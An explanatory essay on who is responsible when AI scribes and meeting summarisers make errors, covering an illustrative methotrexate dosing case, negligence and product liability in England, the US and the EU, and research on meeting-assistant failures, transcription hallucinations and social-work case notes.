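Some errors in AI-drafted notes will reach patients, however carefully clinicians check them. People who argue about who should answer for the harm often treat checking a draft, the duty to make checking possible, and liability for harm as one responsibility. The doctor who saw the patient is usually best placed to check the draft, but managers decide whether she has time to do it. If the patient sues, a court may order an organisation to pay even though its staff never read the note.

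Suppose a hospital rheumatologist starts a man on methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take once a week because daily doses can destroy the bone marrow. She tells him to take 15 mg every Monday and a folic acid tablet on the other days. The AI scribe merges the two instructions and writes "methotrexate 15 mg daily" in the letter to his GP. She signs the letter at the end of a long clinic. The GP copies the dose into a prescription, and two weeks later the patient is in intensive care.

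### Negligence by the doctors who signed

To win a negligence claim in England, the patient has to prove that a doctor owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor and so caused his injury. Courts judge the doctor's conduct by whether a responsible body of doctors would accept it and whether their reasons stand up to scrutiny. The rheumatologist would struggle to meet this test, because weekly dosing is one of the best-known hazards of methotrexate and she had chosen the dose herself.

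She might point out that the physicians in Biro's experiment missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, but a careless habit isn't reasonable just because many doctors share it. The experiment would help her more if the software had omitted a passing remark that any doctor might have forgotten.

Official advice also counts against her. NHS England's guidance on handling patients' information, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, makes the user "responsible and accountable" for what goes into the record. The user must check every draft, within a time that allows a meaningful review. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, requires clear and accurate records in *Good medical practice* (2024), whatever tool the doctor used to write them. Neither document determines the outcome of a civil claim, but a court can treat both as evidence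 of what a reasonable doctor does.

The GP is answerable too, because the GMC holds doctors responsible for the prescriptions they sign. An English court divided liability in a similar case over a handwritten prescription, *Prendergast v Sam & Dee* (1989). A doctor's handwriting was so poor that a pharmacist read Amoxil, an antibiotic, as Daonil, a diabetes drug, and the patient suffered brain damage. The court put 25% of the blame on the doctor and 75% on the pharmacist, who should have noticed that the dose and quantity made no sense for Daonil. A GP who prescribes daily methotrexate has missed a similar warning. The rheumatologist's share would probably be larger than 25%, though, because her letter was legible and the error was in what it said.

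American malpractice law varies by state, but patients have to prove much the same things. According to *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, a post on a US law journal's site, a patient has a claim only if the software makes a clinically significant error, the physician fails to correct it, the resulting note falls below the standard of care, and the error harms the patient. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, requires the person responsible for the patient's care to review and sign entries in the record, whether or not AI was used.

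The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, advised in 2024 that a physician who uses AI is ultimately responsible for it. But the Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, warns that clinicians may put less effort into reviewing notes as they rely more on AI scribes, and may assume that the software captured everything important, according to a September 2026 report in Healthcare Dive.

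### The hospital's liability for its staff and for its own failures

In England the patient would normally sue the trust instead of the rheumatologist. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work (vicarious liability), so the trust would have to pay even if its managers had done nothing wrong. State schemes run by NHS Resolution cover damages for NHS hospitals and general practice. The rheumatologist is therefore unlikely to pay damages herself, although the GMC could still investigate her.

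American hospitals are also liable for the physicians they employ, but many physicians who work there are independent contractors. In that case, the patient has to sue the physician or show that the hospital presented the physician as its employee. The physician's insurer would pay most settlements, but the payment would go into a national database that hospitals check before taking on a doctor.

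A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. Suppose the trust added four patients to every clinic when it introduced the scribe, and nobody has audited a letter since. The patient could argue that the trust ran an unsafe system, whatever the rheumatologist did. Calling the software administrative would not necessarily protect the trust. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), an emergency department receptionist gave a man with a head injury a misleading estimate of the waiting time. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court found the trust liable. It had a duty not to give him misleading information, even though the receptionist had no medical training.

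NHS England has told organisations since April 2025 to expect such claims. Pulse's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS* reported when the first guidance came out that GP practices "may still be liable" for negligence involving AI. The second edition repeats the warning and connects it with a "non-delegable duty", one that an organisation can't discharge by giving the work to someone else. NHS England says there that liability may fall on the trust or practice by default if nobody can establish who else is liable, or if the supplier has too little insurance. The trust could then take the supplier to court.

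In English law a non-delegable duty exists from the start, although that account makes it look like a last resort. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the Supreme Court gave hospital patients as an example of people to whom an organisation can owe one. But the organisation is liable only if the contractor was negligent in doing the work the organisation had taken on. Nobody knows whether a court would regard drafting a letter as part of the patient's care or as a supply of office software. NHS England calls liability for AI "largely uncharted", and Ashfords' *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS* (April 2026), a law firm's commentary, found little case law on scribes.

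The safety duties that NHS England places on organisations matter in court because they help to show what a reasonable trust would have done. Besides the safety case and hazard log, a trust should:

- collect its own monitoring data, separately from the maker's;
- give clinicians a simple way to find and correct errors;
- plan retraining when the product changes;
- limit any pilot to four months;
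- report safety concerns through its incident system, which feeds a national database.

By doing all this, a trust might have found other letters in which "weekly" had become "daily". It would find it hard to blame the rheumatologist alone if it had done none of these things.

Many American states also hold hospitals responsible for unsafe systems. Stanford HAI (2024) describes a Georgia case in which patients alleged that a hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software managed administrative functions, they could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. Some states restrict malpractice claims, for example by requiring an expert's statement at the outset or capping damages. A hospital that calls its AI scribe administrative to avoid regulation might therefore lose some protection when a patient sues.

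### Claims against the maker

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers Great Britain, a patient can claim against the producer of a defective product without proving negligence. The patient must show that the product was less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, given its instructions and warnings. The Act covers goods and electricity, and courts have not settled whether software supplied over the internet counts as goods. A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product if the maker puts it on the market after 9 December 2026, but the directive does not bind England.

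The patient could also sue the maker for negligence. Since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), English courts have considered whether a maker had reason to expect someone to examine its product before it did harm. The maker of an AI scribe would point to its instruction that clinicians must read every draft. The patient's lawyers could then ask for the maker's usage data. If the data showed that clinicians routinely approved letters within five seconds, the maker would have had little reason to expect them to examine a letter closely enough to reveal the fault.

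American courts have also disagreed over whether software is a product. The law firm Hogan Lovells found in *The product vs. service debate* (2023) that most US decisions up to then had suggested that computerised information is not a product. That may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a companion chatbot to go ahead, at least where they concerned the app's design. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, sees courts around the country concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Neither development shows how a court would treat a clinical note.

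The closest American precedent favours makers. HeartWise sold software to clinics that screened people for heart disease. Staff carried out up to 31 physical tests and entered the data, the software produced a report, and a physician used the report to plan treatment, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. After Joshua Sampson died, the administrator of his estate sued the company, the clinic and two physicians. The company escaped liability in the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) because its licence left final medical decisions to the clinic.

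The company had described its software as "a screening program, not a diagnostic program", much as AI scribe makers describe theirs as assistants. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* advises that makers may reduce their legal risk by stating in marketing and training that a tool is an adjunct to medical judgement. A maker can therefore benefit from the word "assistant" whether or not anybody checks the drafts. But the physicians at a HeartWise clinic were interpreting a report, whereas the scribe changed a decision the rheumatologist had already made. A court in another state could treat that change as a fault in the software, and would not have to follow Alabama in any case.

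### What the supply contract can settle

The contract between the trust and the maker can determine which of them ends up paying, but in England it can't remove the patient's claim, because he didn't sign it. NHS England advises trusts to agree roles and liability with suppliers in advance, including for anything the trust adds, such as a template for clinic letters. If the trust's template had a box labelled "daily medication" and nowhere to put weekly drugs, the maker would have a good argument that the trust should share the cost.

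An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, pays only up to its limit. If a court attributes £200,000 of the damages to the software, but the contract caps the maker's liability at a year's fees of £50,000, the hospital has to pay the other £150,000. Some indemnities instead require the hospital to cover the maker's losses.

The AMA wants to change this. Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's October 2026 framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and opposes vendors' indemnity clauses. In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals would be responsible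 for harmful errors when they require staff to use a particular product.

The AMA represents the physicians its proposal would protect, and the scope of that protection depends largely on the words "as intended". The intended use of an AI scribe includes reading the draft, so a physician who signed the methotrexate letter unread would not qualify, though one who read it attentively and missed a subtle omission might. The proposal makes most sense when the physician can't verify what the software relied on, for example because it used incomplete laboratory results. It makes less sense for a dose the physician has just prescribed, which she can usually verify.

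### What no court has decided

In September 2026, Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, though Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer it interviewed, pointed out that such cases take a long time to emerge. The lawsuits filed so far mostly concern recording. A patient in San Diego sued Sharp HealthCare in November 2025 after learning from his notes that an AI scribe had recorded his appointment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He also alleges that the notes falsely recorded his consent, which may be the closest any public case has come to disputing the content of a draft. In April 2026, several patients brought a similar claim against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

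No court in England or the United States appears to have decided how carefully a clinician must read an AI draft, or how to share damages between the person who signed it and the company that made the tool. No court has ruled on whether an AI scribe's note is itself a defective product.

When such a case arrives, the recording may already have been deleted. It would show whether the rheumatologist said "every Monday" or misspoke, but NHS England's guidance allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor safety and accuracy. Patients in England usually have three years to start a claim, so a claim can begin after both are gone. Healthcare Dive points out that the same AI scribe can write a different note each time from the same visit, so running the software again would not settle the matter.

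Patients may also have trouble getting a recording that does exist. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports one of the first American rulings on the question. A Washington judge found that patients had no right to exam-room audio because it served administrative purposes and was like handwritten notes. In England a patient can request both the recording and the transcript under data protection law, and the organisation should stop any deletion once the request arrives. But a patient who has no reason to suspect an error until he falls ill will probably ask after the recording has been deleted.

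Keeping every recording for years would seriously intrude on privacy. A hospital could get much of the benefit by keeping the original draft, the signed version, the AI model's version number and the time between drafting and signing. Those records would show whether the software or a person introduced "daily" and roughly how long anyone spent reading, but not what the rheumatologist said in the room.

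### How California and the EU write human review into law

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must state in each message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human professional. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

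If the rheumatologist's clinic in California sent the patient an AI-drafted summary of his treatment, her review would therefore remove the need to tell him about the AI. A note that stayed in the record would not obviously count as a message to him. The law sets no minimum standard for the review, and because it only governs disclosure, complying with it does not protect her from a malpractice claim. NHS England, by contrast, considers it good practice to state in reviewed letters that an ambient scribe helped write them.

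The EU's AI Act separates the maker's part in human oversight from the deployer's more clearly than any of the laws above. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. The maker must build some of these safeguards into the product and identify others for the deployer to put in place.

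Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the hospital. It must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, tell the maker about risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if the system becomes dangerous. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. Neither article sets a minimum time for review, but a hospital that gave its doctors no time for it would have trouble showing that it had given them the necessary support.

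But these duties probably do not apply to ordinary AI scribes. Medical software is high-risk under the Act mainly when it counts as a medical device and needs certification by an outside body. A scribe that only summarises conversations, and whose maker claims no medical purpose for it, would normally not meet that test, though one that suggests diagnoses probably would. The Act also lists some high-risk uses directly, including triage of emergency patients, but not note-taking. A regulator could take a broader view of summaries, since doctors rely on them when treating patients.

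The duties are not yet in force either. An amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act does not apply in England, but a British maker that sells a high-risk system in the EU will have to comply.

### A division based on control

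Under the laws above, ordinary scribes are subject to little more than an old rule about signatures. A better division would give each party the duties that only it can carry out.

| Party | Duty | Evidence that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Checks what only someone present can know, such as what she examined, how sure she was and which dose she chose | The letter contradicts what she decided, and she had time to read it |
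| Hospital | Provides time for review, training, audits and incident reporting | Clinic lists leave no time for review, or nobody has audited a letter since the launch |
| Maker | Publishes error rates, gives notice of model changes and shows the source of each statement | Several hospitals report the same fault after an update that the maker did not announce |
| Patient | None, but may ask for a correction | Not applicable |

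In the methotrexate case, responsibility under this division depends on what investigators find. If the rheumatologist had two minutes for each letter and signed this one after four seconds, the failure was mainly hers. If the trust had filled those two minutes with extra patients, it shares the blame. If 12 hospitals had already told the maker that the latest model was turning weekly doses into daily ones, the maker should have warned the trust before the letter went out. More than one of these can be true. The maker's silence would not excuse the rheumatologist for missing an error in a dose she had set herself, but it would be a good reason for the maker to pay part of the damages.

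Showing the source of each statement could have helped her directly. Clicking on "15 mg daily" would have taken her to the words "15 milligrams every Monday, and folic acid the other days". Published error rates would have helped the trust before it bought the product, if they showed dose errors separately. With notice of a model change, the trust would have known when to audit more letters than usual.

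Makers may object to the cost. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, which represents American device makers, has urged the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally prefer to leave monitoring to developers because they find it hard to spot flaws in an opaque system. A hospital can't inspect the model, but a maker can't tell from an edited draft whether the doctor was correcting an error or changing her mind. Monitoring therefore needs both the maker's tests and the hospital's audits.

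The patient, by contrast, has rights over the record but no duty to check it. In England, patients can ask the trust to correct inaccurate or incomplete information, and American privacy law gives them a similar right to request an amendment. Healthwatch has collected cases in which patients found mistakes. But a patient who has never taken methotrexate has no reason to question a daily dose, and someone who is confused, very ill or unable to read English may not see the letter at all. A trust that relied on patients to catch errors would leave the most vulnerable patients least protected.

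### Whether shared duties blur accountability

The usual objection to sharing duties is that nobody ends up accountable. After the methotrexate overdose, the rheumatologist blames the timetable, the trust blames the software, and the maker blames the rheumatologist for not reading the letter. The patient, still in hospital, has to work out whom to sue, whereas under the old rule it would have been whoever signed the letter.

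English law already meets part of this objection. If several parties are liable for the same injury, the patient can usually recover all his damages from any one of them, and that party can then claim contributions from the rest. A trust could therefore compensate him first and settle the maker's share afterwards. Many American states limit some or all defendants to their own share of the damages, so a patient there who sues only one party may not recover the full amount. In those states, the objection is a good reason to make the hospital pay the full damages and recover the maker's share itself.

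The other part of the objection is that each party may leave the checking to the others. This is less likely when their duties differ, but still possible. The rheumatologist's signature should therefore continue to mean that she has read the letter and believes it to be true, and the trust's audits should test whether it does.

The division works least well in a small general practice. A GP partner who buys an AI scribe for herself and two colleagues is both clinician and deployer. She can set aside time to review notes, but three doctors produce too few notes to reveal a rare fault, and a large supplier has little reason to negotiate with her about model changes. NHS England tells practices that lack the skills to write a safety case to ask for help from their integrated care board, which plans local health services. The board could also pool audits from all its practices and negotiate a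 single contract for them.

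## Meeting notes, where often nobody signs

Most meetings have no equivalent of the doctor who signs each note in even the smallest general practice. When the software emails its summary to everyone invited before anyone has read it, the miss rate in the residual-error formula is 100%, because nobody has checked the summary for errors.

Asking somebody to sign the summary would solve only part of the problem. A GP knows whether she listened to her patient's chest, but whether a meeting decided something depends on what a dozen people understood, and they may leave with different ideas about it. Each can vouch for their own words, but less confidently for anyone else's. Some also have a stake in what was decided. A manager who wanted a proposal to pass may see nothing to correct in a summary that records agreement.

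Meeting notes also get little outside supervision. Doctors answer to a regulator for their records, but meeting organisers usually don't. Medical device law doesn't add oversight either, because the MHRA does not treat summarising a meeting as a medical purpose, even a meeting of clinical experts. Mistakes are also hard to correct, because a colleague who has already read the first version may never open the corrected one.

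### How a suggestion becomes a decision

For example, a hospital eye clinic might hold a meeting about patients who miss appointments. Helen, the clinic manager, says that staff could perhaps phone patients the day before instead of texting them, maybe from March. Tom, who runs reception, says he would have to see whether he has enough staff. Ruth, a nurse, offers to find out how many patients missed appointments last year. The summary reads: "Decision: phone calls replace text reminders from 1 March. Action: Ruth to organise the phone rota."

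The notes record Helen's tentative suggestion as a decision and assign Ruth a task that might have been Tom's. Tom and Ruth shared a microphone, so the software may have confused their voices. It may also have used a template with headings for decisions and actions, which language models tend to fill. Phone calls, text reminders, March and Ruth all came up in the meeting, so a quick search of the transcript would not expose the mistake. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in dialogue summaries, calls this "wrong linking", meaning that the summary links real items incorrectly.

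Ruth notices the task, assumes the software got it wrong and ignores it. Tom doesn't see his name on the list, so he doesn't look into staffing. Helen never opens the email. A colleague in IT, who was on leave that day, reads it carefully and switches off the text messages on 1 March. For the next fortnight, patients get neither a text nor a call.

Helen, Tom and Ruth could each have corrected part of the summary, but it was nobody's job to do so. The easiest fix would have been for Helen to close the item in the meeting by saying "We haven't decided, and Tom will check staffing by Friday". The others could then have objected, and the recording would have contained a plain statement for the software to copy.

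### Errors in tests of meeting assistants

Microsoft researchers searched for failures in meeting assistants, which answer questions about a meeting from its transcript, and found both kinds of error seen at the eye clinic. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) used language models to write questions that a participant might naturally ask about 20 meetings. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a score of 3 or lower on either counted as a failure. Each round focused on the kinds of question that had caused failures in earlier rounds.

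The search found 1,049 failures across three OpenAI models, each of which answered roughly 3,400 questions. Most often (27.3% of failures), the assistant turned a vague remark into a confident claim. It named the wrong speaker in 16.0% of failures, reported a discussion as a settled decision in 13.4%, and invented a task or added details to one in 10.4%. The table converts the percentages for each model into approximate numbers of failures.

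| Failure | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | 102 | 47 | 19 |
| Discussion reported as a decision | 65 | 61 | 15 |
| Invented or over-specified task | 52 | 29 | 28 |
| All failures | 523 | 349 | 177 |

GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three, named the wrong speaker and overstated decisions much less often than GPT-4.1, but it invented about as many tasks. The comparison is rough because the search adapted its questions to each model. Developers have also released better models since. Still, a team that upgrades its software should not assume that the task list has improved as much as the rest of the summary.

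These figures don't measure how many errors an ordinary summary contains, because Khairy and colleagues tested answers to questions and were looking for failures. On five of the transcripts, their method found failures in 7.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% when they chose the kinds of question at random. The scoring model also missed some planted errors. It caught 93 of 95 statements attributed to the wrong speaker, but only 44 of 56 altered numbers. However, the assistants worked from existing transcripts with the speakers already labelled. In a live meeting, there would also be errors in transcribing words and identifying speakers.

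GPT-5.2-chat failed on 7.0% of questions about informal product design meetings, compared with 3.4% of those about parliamentary sessions, where people speak in turn. A chair who has people speak in turn may therefore help the software make fewer errors, although a larger share of the parliamentary failures were severe.

Khairy and colleagues did not test whether participants would notice any of these errors. Research on how people correct meeting summaries is scarce, so nobody can reliably estimate what share of errors teams miss, even when they read the summaries.

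### Invented sentences in transcripts

A summary can also go wrong because the transcript contains words that nobody spoke. In the best-known study of this problem, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank. This research collection contains speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they introduced violence or implied a false authority. Invented passages were more common in recordings with long pauses.

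A meeting is much longer than a clip, so its transcript is more likely to contain an invention. If one clip in a hundred contains one, a conversation as long as 30 clips would have about a one in four chance. That happens to match *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), which found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one of them, Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much" to an interviewee's account of her mother's death.

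Researchers now understand the fault better and can reduce it, but it persists. It is worst when nobody is speaking, as when people wait for a late colleague. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that in a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues, a later version of Whisper wrote text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.88% for the same version on different recordings. They cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity, with little loss of accuracy on real speech.

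Newer speech models have the problem too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that several of them produced text for at least 25% of files containing only noise, compared with 4.5% for a model trained to detect when a signal was too uncertain to transcribe. Some other models were trained on Whisper's transcripts and may have picked up its errors.

Much of the text that Whisper produces from silence is harmless, such as repeated acknowledgements or phrases from film subtitles. But an invented "okay" could matter if it came just after somebody asked whether everyone agreed.

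### Four uses of a meeting note

How much any of these errors matters depends on what people do with the note.

| Use | Errors people can tolerate | Errors they can't | Who is placed to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private recall | Most errors that the reader would recognise | False details she no longer remembers well enough to doubt | The reader, if she was there |
| Shared task list | Poor wording and missing discussion | A wrong name or deadline, or an invented or missing task | Each person named, and the chair for missing tasks |
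| Formal minutes | Missing discussion that had no bearing on the outcome | A wrong decision, or a missing objection or conflict of interest | The minute-taker, the chair and then the meeting |
| Evidence in a later decision or dispute | Very few | Any change in who said what, or how firmly | Someone with the recording and no stake in the outcome |

A team could adopt the rule that no task on the list counts until the person named has accepted it. Ruth would have declined the phone rota, and Helen would have found out that nobody was organising one. The rule doesn't catch tasks that the software left out, because nobody receives a request to accept them, so the chair has to look for those.

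Minutes, unlike clinical notes, are supposed to leave out most of what people said. An AI summary may be better if it drops ten minutes of argument. But a director who voted against a purchase may later need proof that she did, so her objection has to stay in.

The hardest cases arise when a note is later used for a different purpose. For example, someone might turn on the software to help her remember a meeting, and two years later a dismissed colleague's lawyers ask for the summary. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, warns that AI transcripts and summaries may have to be disclosed in litigation, and that people in the UK and EU can request those that contain their personal data. Summaries that a company keeps without checking could therefore become evidence.

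### How boards supervise their minutes

Company boards had a way to check minutes before AI drafting tools existed. A company secretary or other minute-taker drafts them, the chair often reads them, and the directors correct and approve them at the next meeting. UK companies must keep board minutes for at least ten years.

Clifford Chance recommends using AI in this routine as a temporary aid. Its briefing draws on guidance that the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland published in November 2026. The secretary may consult the AI summary when drafting, but should check it for omissions, lost context and statements attributed to the wrong person, and verify its list of actions before relying on it. Once the directors have approved the minutes, the company should delete the AI material unless it has a legal reason to keep it. The company should also name someone to oversee the tool, let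 that person switch it off when a sensitive subject comes up, and disable automatic sharing.

The briefing gives an example similar to the one at the eye clinic, but with higher stakes. A board discusses possible job cuts, and the software records the cuts as decided. Many countries require employers to inform or consult workers' representatives about major changes, sometimes with criminal penalties for failing to do so. A false record of a decision could trigger those duties while the directors are still weighing their options.

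The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) and the Governance Institute of Australia updated their joint statement on minutes in 2025, after taking advice from two barristers. AICD's *Effective board minutes and the use of AI* reaffirms that professional judgement is important and suggests safeguards for boards that use AI. AICD's *Mitigating risk when using AI in the boardroom* adds that AI tools may perform poorly with strong accents, fast talkers and interruptions, and recommends that boards have governance procedures in place before relying on them.

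In this arrangement the tool assists the note-taker rather than replacing them, but approval comes late. Directors on a board that meets every three months may be approving minutes of a meeting they barely remember. By then, people will long since have acted on an action list sent out on the day of the meeting. The secretary therefore has to check decisions and tasks within a day or two, but can leave the rest until the minutes are due.

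Few ordinary teams have a secretary, and a supplier's terms can't make up for that. The terms can require users to check the output, but in a meeting of 12 people that leaves open which of them should do it. Clifford Chance advises companies not to assume that a supplier's tool complies with the law, and to check it themselves.

### Social-work case notes

Social work case notes share features with both consultation notes and meeting notes. Like a GP, a social worker who visits a family is there in person and takes professional responsibility for the record. But as in a meeting, she talks to several people who may disagree with one another. Much of what she writes down is contested, such as whether a father seemed angry or a mother was coping, and the note may influence whether a child stays at home.

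For a 2025 study of AI transcription, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland (Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*). One social worker caught a draft indicating that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. Another described cases where a colleague had not proofread properly, and wrong names or talk about somebody's cat ended up in a child's file (Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*). The interviews show that errors get past review but don't measure how often this happens.

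The institute's Imogen Parker writes that social workers take full responsibility for what the tools produce. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that some spend a few minutes checking a document and others spend hours. Parker also accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes at least as good as an overstretched social worker's. Most interviewees were enthusiastic.

A social worker can catch a false report of suicidal thoughts because she knows what her client said, but she would find it much harder to catch a slight, consistent bias. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) describes research in which Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. Each summary might look reasonable by itself. Only someone who compares many summaries can see the difference,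 so the maker or the local authority has to do that check.

Care homes have begun to experiment with similar tools. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) reports on a prototype tested on 40 real conversations between care workers and residents in Austria. Every summary contained useful information, but also something inaccurate or irrelevant. The result counts inaccuracies together with irrelevant details, which could be as harmless as a remark about the weather, so it doesn't show how many summaries would have misled anyone.

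Social workers may have more time to check AI drafts than physicians. In a pilot at Swindon Borough Council, an AI tool cut the average time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The assessment conversation also fell from 90 minutes to 30. A half-hour conversation is perhaps 4,500 words, or about 18 minutes of reading. A social worker could therefore compare the whole transcript with the draft and still save more than two hours, whereas the physicians in the Los Angeles trial saved at most two minutes per AI-drafted note.

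The department gives no figures on accuracy, and a shorter conversation might mean the social worker hears less. Managers may also want to use the saved time for other work. One told the Ada Lovelace researchers about a plan to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. Parker wants employers to protect the saved time for review.

The British government did not publish its first guidance on AI covering both children's and adults' social care in England until 20 November 2026. The guidance is non-statutory and mainly for local authorities, according to the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). Isabelle Trowler, the department's chief social worker, said of AI that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use", which shifts some of the responsibility away from the person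 who signs.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), separate advice for adult care providers, requires a member of care staff to review any care plan that AI helped to write. Social workers must also still meet their own professional standards, which include keeping clear and accurate records, as Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care* reminds its staff.

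The family could help with checking too. A mother who reads the summary of a visit knows whether she said she was struggling to cope, and can object before the note reaches a court. She may be too frightened or unwell to object, so her silence should not count as approval, and she may also dispute things that are true. But the Ada Lovelace researchers point out that people use these records to understand important events in their lives and to seek redress, which is a good reason to show them a draft early.

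### Whether the person who turns on the tool should answer for it

The simplest proposal for ordinary meetings is to make whoever turns on the tool responsible for its summary. That person chose to use it, was usually in the room, and is easy to identify.

But the person who starts a recording may not be able to check the result. At the eye clinic, a junior receptionist might press the button because she booked the room. If the summary included a decision that was never made, she would have to tell her manager so, perhaps on a subject she had not followed. If she kept quiet, she would take the blame for an error that Helen could have corrected in seconds, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

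Sometimes the employer has set the tool to join every call, so no participant turns it on. Two participants may bring their own tools and produce summaries that disagree. If people are blamed for turning the tool on, they may record meetings privately with software their employer has not approved. Parker already reports "shadow use" of general-purpose tools in social work.

It would be better to make whoever sends a summary responsible for it. The software would deliver its draft only to one person, normally the chair, who would send it to everyone else. By sending it, she would confirm that she had read the decisions and tasks and believed they were right, much as a clinician does by signing. Whoever turned on the tool would have the smaller duty of telling people it was running and making sure somebody had agreed to check the draft. If an employer sets the software to send summaries automatically,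 the employer should be responsible for them, because it removed the chance for a person to intervene before they went out.

If each check takes three minutes, a team with ten recorded meetings a week will spend half an hour a week following this rule. A busy chair may also press "send" without reading, as some physicians in Biro's experiment probably did with their drafts. She is less likely to do so if she has to confirm only a short list of decisions and tasks, and if the people named then have to accept their tasks. If she has no time even for that, she can keep the draft to herself as a memory aid, where most of its errors would do little harm.
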